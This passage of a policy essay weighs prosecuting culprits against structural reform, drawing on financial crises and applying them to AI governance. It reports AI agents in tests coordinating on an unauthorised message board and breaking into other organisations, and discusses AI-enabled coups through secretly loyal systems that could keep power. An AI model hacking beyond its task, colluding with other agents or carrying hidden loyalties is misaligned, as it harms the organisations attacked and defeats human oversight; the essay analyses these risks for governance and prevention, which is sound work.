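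A reform meant to prevent runs may have made the run of March 2020 worse. Since 2016, money market funds had been able to block withdrawals once their liquid assets fell below 30%, and in March 2020 investors left faster from funds close to this threshold. As in China, the prospect of a halt gave people a reason to get out before it happened. The SEC removed the link to the threshold in 2023.

The post-2008 rules achieved much of their purpose for banks but did not remove the danger of runs from the financial system. They compare well with the prosecutions after 2008, which did not increase the banks' capital.

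### Failures between AI agents

An AI rule would need to cover the connections between companies as well as the companies themselves. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Australian government commissioned and published in August, sort these connections by how much common governance the agents have:

- One organisation may control every agent, as when an insurer processes claims internally. It can change or stop the whole system.
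- Several organisations may use a shared platform, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. Each can stop only its own agents, but the platform can set conditions for all of them.
- Agents may also meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. Controls then depend on shared standards, public infrastructure and collective action.

OpenAI's July test began in the first category, since OpenAI ran all the agents on the message board. Critch's production web would mostly belong in the third. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures in the third category come from interactions that no single organisation can control. They identify who could act on each risk and which risks nobody can currently act on.

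The report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to anything. A platform could already enforce identity checks or spending limits on its users' agents, but limits on the open internet would need common technical standards or a law. The halts of August 2015 also suggest that anyone designing an emergency stop for agents should test linked systems together, because stopping the agents that order supplies while others keep promising deliveries could create a new failure.

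### Investigating incidents without a defendant

The research group METR wants AI companies to record incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review the investigations. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

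An investigation would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour. It would also check whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data. They might also train a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

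If every developer took part, investigators could compare incidents and find out whether common training methods were responsible. At present, a company can refuse access. OpenAI agreed to let METR assess the July attack, but no American law appears to require such an independent investigation. Congress could give an agency the power to demand evidence, as the NTSB can after a crash.

Investigators can find a cause, but others have to remove it. The SEC staff's account of 24 August 2015 made no recommendations, and the exchanges then used its findings to change how trading restarts. AI has no similar body that could turn an investigator's findings into a rule for every developer.

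### Slowing down together

A company that slows down alone may lose its position without making the race safer. For example, a company with a two-month lead over its closest rival would end up four months behind if it alone stopped for six months to work on safety, but it would keep its lead if both companies stopped for that time.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* treats speed as a collective problem of this kind, as does *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

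Evaluators could make it harder for a company to hide dangerous results, but they would slow companies down only if they could delay a release. The second step would affect pace more directly, but competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking the Sherman Act. Congress could permit such an agreement or impose the same limit on everyone. The third step would require countries to check one another's compliance. Neither the letter nor the essay binds anyone, and the pledges that followed cover only the evaluators.

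Slower development would not necessarily prevent a structural loss of control, because companies could keep handing decisions to the models they already have. But it would give regulators more time to write rules about this practice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to do four things:

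- monitor what their models can do and whether they try to break into other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them too
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the process and make sure that problems get fixed

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If a company publicly promised an audit and skipped it, the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps accuse it of deceiving customers, but enforcement would be slow and uncertain.

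CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well. In early December, it was therefore too soon to say whether the accord had changed anything.

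The accord has two weaknesses. Companies hire their own auditors, as banks paid the agencies that gave top ratings to their CDOs before 2008. The controls also apply to each company's own models, so a company could pass every audit while its customers gave up human oversight to keep up with one another. The accord could reduce break-ins like those of 2026, but it does little about the production web.

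### Delay, lobbying and displaced risk

Structural reform is often slow. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twentieth Amendment* (2020) records that the SEC did not make the price bands permanent until April 2019, almost nine years after the flash crash. The new reopening procedure took effect 27 months after the morning that showed the need for it. An AI rule that took as long could arrive several generations of models too late. Prosecutions are slow too, and almost ten years passed between the crash and Sarao's sentence. But the exchanges had a crude trading pause within five weeks of the crash and improved it later. AI regulators could do the same if they already had the legal power to act.

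Industry can also weaken a rule or turn it to its own advantage. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking AI developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) said Trump had delayed signing the stricter version after the industry objected.

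The exchanges had a great deal of influence over the price bands. They vote on changes, while brokers and investors can only advise. After August 2015, an SEC advisory group suggested letting trading continue within the bands instead of halting it, but the exchanges chose their own solution. Their rule still reduced the number of bad trades. The SEC had to approve it, the exchanges had to supply data every month, and government economists could check their claims. Outsiders have less information about AI. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the still-confidential voluntary framework behind the June order.

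The danger that risk will move elsewhere is harder to answer, and depends partly on whether a rule covers an activity or a type of company. Price bands apply to a share on every trading venue in the country, so a seller cannot avoid them by using another exchange. Capital rules apply to banks, so a borrower can avoid them by going to another kind of lender. An AI rule limited to the six companies that signed the accord would have the same weakness as the capital rules, since customers could switch to another developer's open-weight model. A rule for every automated system that approves loans or controls a power grid would be harder to avoid, whoever had built the model. It still would not apply abroad, and companies in stricter countries would complain, as they do in Critch's story, that they were losing business to companies elsewhere.

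## When is it right to pursue culprits?

Someone has to pursue those who break a rule, even when the rule binds every company. A capital requirement achieves little if a bank can falsify its accounts without consequences, and an audit of an AI model achieves little if the company can hide test results from the auditor. In some crises, offenders have also done a large part of the damage, and a suspected plot is sometimes real.

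### Two banking crises with many convictions

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly to homebuyers. Between 1980 and 1994, 1,295 of them failed, and the clean-up had cost $161 billion by the end of 1995, according to *The Failure of Madison Guaranty and the Savings & Loan Crisis*, an appendix to an independent counsel's report. From October 1988 to March 1997, the Justice Department charged 1,955 people with major crimes connected with thrifts. Courts convicted 1,690 of them and sentenced 1,149 to prison.

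Most other published counts differ from this one because they stop earlier. The Justice Department (1990) reported 231 convictions in August 1990, and Deseret News' *Justice Department boasts 905 convictions in S&L scandal* gives 905 up to June 1992. The running total had passed Rakoff's figure of more than 800 some months before that. Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Defendants charged and convicted in major financial institution fraud prosecutions* (1996) lists 1,599 by September 1995. Its larger figure of 5,651 includes frauds at banks and credit unions. Its yearly figures add up to 371 by September 1990, so the count of 231 was probably incomplete or covered a shorter period.

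In the fullest count, a case was "major" if, for example, the fraud involved at least $100,000 or the defendant was an officer, director or owner. The 1,690 can therefore include borrowers and property valuers as well as people who ran thrifts.

L. William Seidman, a former head of the deposit insurance agency, said that investigators had found fraud at 60% of the failed thrifts and that it was the main cause of failure at half of those. A national commission estimated in 1993 that fraud accounted for only 10–15% of the losses, which would be roughly $16–24 billion of the clean-up cost. Both figures could be right if the thrifts that fraud ruined were mostly small. Thrifts also lost heavily on speculative commercial property, and they had been in trouble earlier because they borrowed short-term and lent long-term.

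It is hard to tell what the convictions achieved. No thrift failed in the 21 months before April 1998, but Congress had rewritten the industry's rules in 1989 and the weakest thrifts had already closed. Prosecutors had charged only about one in seven suspects in Texas and one in four in California. By mid-1992, courts had ordered offenders to repay $439 million, about 5% of the losses in the cases brought. The better argument for these prosecutions, which holds even if the convictions prevented nothing, is that people had stolen from thrifts and taxpayers then had to repay the depositors.

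In Iceland, crime was closer to the centre of the crisis. The country's three main banks collapsed within days in October 2008, when they were about ten times the size of the national economy. Parliament set up a Special Prosecutor, whose office had about 100 staff by 2010–2012 (Gunnlaugsson 2019, *How Did the Icelandic Criminal Justice System Respond to the Banking Collapse*). An office of the same size relative to population would have about 100,000 staff in the United States, where the FBI had 120 agents reviewing reports of mortgage fraud before the crash.

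The best-known case concerned Kaupthing, one of the three banks. In September 2008, a sheikh from Qatar appeared to buy 5% of its shares. This made the bank look sound, but Kaupthing had lent all the money for the purchase. In February 2015, Iceland's Supreme Court confirmed the convictions of three of the bank's leaders and a large shareholder. Their final prison sentences ranged from four to five and a half years.

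*Criminal Proceedings in the Wake of the Icelandic Banking Crisis* (Gunnarsson and Stefánsson, 2020) explains that all three banks had manipulated their share prices, often by lending to buyers who owned little except those shares. If a bank with $100 million of shareholders' money lends a company $20 million to buy new shares in the bank, its accounts show $120 million to absorb losses, but the extra $20 million disappears if the shares become worthless. These crimes helped make the banks fragile, whereas the Credit Suisse trader Kareem Serageldin only hid losses that already existed.

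Iceland's prosecutors also had an advantage over American ones because the state had let the old banks fail and set up new ones under new managers. This made investigation easier, and nobody had to worry that a trial would bring down a bank.

By November 2016, Icelandic courts had sentenced more than 20 bankers to a total of 63 years in prison. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iceland seeks closure 10 years after financial crash* reports that by October 2018 the total was 99 years for more than 30 people. Nobody has isolated the effect of these sentences on later banking, because Iceland adopted stricter banking rules and controls on moving money abroad in the same period. The speed and scale of the campaign also raised doubts about its fairness. Icelandic lawyers criticised the use of phone taps and the limits on what defendants could see. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights found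 that one of the judges in the Kaupthing case had not appeared impartial, because his son had worked for the bank.

### From exposure to reform

Exposing individuals can also help to change the law, even if no court convicts them. In March 1932, the US Senate authorised an inquiry into the stock market, which had crashed in 1929. The inquiry made little progress until January 1933, when the banking committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor. According to the US Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*, Pecora and his staff read thousands of internal documents, and he called famous bankers to testify because newspapers would cover them.

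Charles Mitchell, chairman of National City Bank, admitted that he had earned $1.2 million in 1929 and sold shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. His bank had raised $50 million from investors and, without telling them, used it to buy control of Cuban sugar businesses after its loans to the industry went bad. Mitchell soon offered his resignation, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal tax evasion.

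Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act in 1934. The acts required companies to disclose much more when they sold shares to the public, and created a new agency, the SEC, to supervise trading. These duties applied across the market, including to companies Pecora had never examined.

Congress would probably have passed some securities law without the Pecora hearings, though perhaps a weaker one. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised financial reform before the hearings stirred public outrage, and voters elected him and a large Democratic majority in November 1932, two months before Pecora joined the inquiry. The crash, the Depression and the banking crisis of 1933 also helped to create the climate for reform, according to a chapter by the law professor Michael Perino, summarised in *Perino on Financial Reform in the New Deal* (2012). The SEC Historical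 Society gives the more usual account, which credits Pecora with fanning the outrage that made it politically possible for Roosevelt to keep his promise.

Anger at individuals can also lead to the wrong reform. In VoxEU's *Is the New Deal in banking a guide for today?*, the economic historian Eugene White argues that the hearings used selective evidence against banks that sold securities through affiliated companies. Congress separated commercial and investment banking in the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which Senator Carter Glass had wanted for his own reasons. Economists later found that securities sold through bank affiliates defaulted less often than those sold by independent investment banks, and that banks with such affiliates were less likely to fail. White thinks that mistakes by the Federal Reserve were the main cause of the Depression, yet the Federal Reserve gained power. He does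 not object to the disclosure laws.

The Pecora hearings are the best counterexample to the worry that a visible culprit weakens support for wider reform. They probably helped reform because Pecora asked about practices that other banks shared, and because politicians were already preparing laws.

### Personal liability before the harm

The threat of personal loss may also change what people do before they cause harm. Rakoff thinks that prosecuting individuals deters wrongdoing far better than making companies set up compliance departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. judge asks*. He bases this on experience, but a change in nineteenth-century marriage law let economists test part of the idea.

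When a bank failed in New England in the 1860s and 1870s, its managers could owe money personally. Creditors could traditionally take property that a banker's wife had brought into the marriage, but new laws protected this property for couples who married after the change. A couple in which the banker owned $20,000 and his wife brought $30,000 could lose all $50,000 if they married before the law changed, but only his $20,000 if they married afterwards.

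Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared banks between 1867 and 1880 by whether their managers had married before or after a law that reduced the managers' liability. Banks whose managers married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

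Men who married later were probably younger on average, and younger men may take more risks anyway. But age alone would not explain why the effect was strongest where the law protected the most property. The result is harder to apply to AI, because insurance often covers executives against such claims today, and an AI accident could cost far more than anyone owns. The threat would also deter managers from causing only those harms that a court could trace to their company.

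Making managers personally liable for the losses they cause is a structural response, since it changes the incentives of every manager in an industry. It works only if managers expect courts to collect from the individuals responsible, so this structural response depends on pursuing culprits.

### Real plots and useful delays

Somebody might also plan a loss of control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which AI could end a plotter's dependence on people who might refuse to cooperate:

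- A head of state or military leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI company builds secret loyalty into its systems. These systems help to create the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until an army uses them.
- A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, propaganda, hacking or weapons design.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system, along with a few trusted researchers, and begins to use it for personal ends. Such a group might command an enormous workforce of AIs. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the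 company could run between a million and ten billion copies of its system, and a plotter would have little need to recruit people who might reveal the plan.

The argument depends on AI systems that outperform the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try this, and they think the most plausible plotters would at first want only moderate power. If so, investigators looking for a plan to take over the country might find nothing until late.

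Structural pressure could also give a plotter an opportunity. An army might adopt autonomous weapons too quickly for fear that a rival would do so first, and a president could then use those weapons at home. Someone certain that every loss of human influence was structural might not notice such a plot. A contributor to the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, which would make it easy for systems with other goals to keep that power.

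Arresting the plotters early could prevent an AI-enabled coup, because few people would have the access needed to stage one. But if AI systems were already secretly loyal to someone, they might carry on the coup without that person. Most of the measures that Davidson and colleagues recommend would apply to everyone, before any coup is attempted. Developers would let outsiders search models for secret loyalties and adopt security that even senior executives could not bypass. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers so that nobody controlled enough of it to stage a coup.

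Removing one participant can also be worthwhile when nobody planned the loss of control, if others would take a long time to replace that participant, as they did with the suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients. The delay helps most if somebody uses it to make a rule that will also bind the replacement.

### Competition as an excuse

Guilty people may also prefer a structural explanation. At a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in January 2010, Lloyd Blankfein, the head of Goldman Sachs, compared the crisis to a series of hurricanes. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, replied that people had caused the crisis. Unlike a hurricane, a panic becomes more likely when bankers borrow too much. Gunnlaugsson lists the worldwide credit shortage among the causes of Iceland's collapse, but thinks the country's banks would have failed even without it.

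An AI company can similarly argue that competitors would overtake it if it were more careful. OpenAI came close to this argument when it told California that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge. Such a claim can be true without excusing a particular decision. Competition may explain why OpenAI tested its agents on very hard hacking exercises, but it doesn't explain well why the company let the tests continue after the alarm of 27 June, because pausing for a few days to investigate would probably have done the company little harm.

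The excuse is stronger the more the culprit would have lost by being careful. A small company that would have gone bankrupt deserves more understanding than a large one that would have lost a week. Criminal courts are stricter. A defendant who pleads duress must generally show a threat of death or serious injury, so fear of losing customers is not a defence.

How the company responds to competitive pressure also matters. If competition forces it to take risks it would rather avoid, it should want a rule that binds its competitors too. A company that claims to have no choice but lobbies against every such rule is hard to believe. Its record on several proposals is better evidence than its position on one bill, since it might have honest objections to that bill.

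Officials can also use a worldwide crisis as an excuse for their own failures. Iceland's official inquiry blamed politicians and regulators as well as bankers. A special court later convicted the former prime minister, Geir Haarde, on one of four charges but did not punish him, as reported in JURIST's *Iceland ex-PM convicted of single charge over role in banking collapse* (2012).

### Young's two models of responsibility

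The political philosopher Iris Marion Young explained how people can punish wrongdoers without treating them as the whole problem. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. That leaves her unable to pay the three months' rent a landlord wants in advance, and she faces homelessness although nobody has broken a law or set out to harm her.

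Courts use what Young called the liability model. They look back at a harm and pick out the people whose wrongful acts caused it, which usually clears everyone else. In her social connection model, everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to work together to change it, even though they are not guilty of anything. The responsibility is greater for people who have power over the structure, benefit from it or can easily organise.

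Young did not want the second model to replace the first. In the clothing industry, one of her main examples, a factory owner who breaks labour laws deserves punishment. But other factories still face pressure to produce cheaply, so brands, shoppers and governments share a responsibility to reduce that pressure. Similarly, in Critch's production web, a court could punish a company that lied to a regulator about its software. The companies that told the truth but gave up human oversight would still have to help agree on a common limit.

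The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, thought Young was too lenient. Nussbaum saw no reason to spare people blame if they have a duty to help change a structure and do nothing for years. She seems right about very powerful people. The head of an AI company who has understood a danger for years and opposed every shared rule is in a different position from a customer who uses a chatbot.

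Prosecution and reform can still conflict. Both may need the same investigators, and a promise of immunity that encourages engineers to report incidents can prevent a later trial. Limited immunity like that of American pilots would reduce the conflict.

### Four questions about a suspect

The following questions combine tests and cases discussed so far and do not come from any single source.

1. Would the harm stop if this party vanished? If so, removing it is worth considering even if it broke no law.
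2. Did unconnected parties behave in the same way? If so, shared incentives or methods are a likely cause. Investigators need to check that the parties really are unconnected, because landlords who use the same pricing software may not be.
3. Is there evidence of agreement or concealment, such as deleted messages or false statements? Profit alone is not enough.
4. How soon would a substitute appear? If it would take years, removal might be useful by itself. If it would take days, a rule for everyone is more urgent.

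The table applies them to the trader convicted after the flash crash and to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

| Question | Sarao and the flash crash | OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Would the harm stop? | Probably not | Yes for this attack, because OpenAI ran all the agents, but removing one model would not have been enough |
| Did unconnected parties behave in the same way? | Other traders also spoofed, but most selling that day had lawful reasons | Yes, Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations during tests |
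| Is there evidence of agreement or concealment? | He meant his orders to mislead, but nothing suggests that he planned a crash | Agents worked together on an unauthorised message board, but no court has found that staff planned or hid the attack |
| How soon would a substitute appear? | Other spoofers were already active, and later disruptions had other triggers | Another model could run the same tests at once |

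Prosecutors were right to charge Sarao with spoofing, but regulators who wanted to prevent another crash had to change trading rules. OpenAI should answer for the damage its agents did, if necessary under strict liability, and investigators should find out why its staff continued after the alarm. New testing rules should cover every developer, since OpenAI was not the only one with the problem.

Answering the questions can take months, and the harm may continue in the meantime. Officials should start with measures they can reverse, such as suspending a test, before they close a company or retaliate against a country. They also have to decide how many companies a suspension should cover.

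Suppose five companies run similar tests and one of them has caused a break-in. Officials think it equally likely that the company was careless or that the shared method is dangerous. If the method is dangerous, each company will cause another break-in every month. Suspending only the suspect's tests would therefore leave an even chance of four break-ins a month, or two on average. Suspending all five companies' tests would prevent these break-ins, but there is an even chance that four of the companies would be stopping unnecessarily. A short suspension of all the tests is easier to justify if the break-ins are serious and pausing would do little harm. It should have an end date, so that officials have to explain what they have learned before they extend it.

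Prosecutors can interview staff and order companies to keep their records before the structural questions are answered. If they wait, messages that show what people knew can disappear, and the time limit for bringing charges keeps running.
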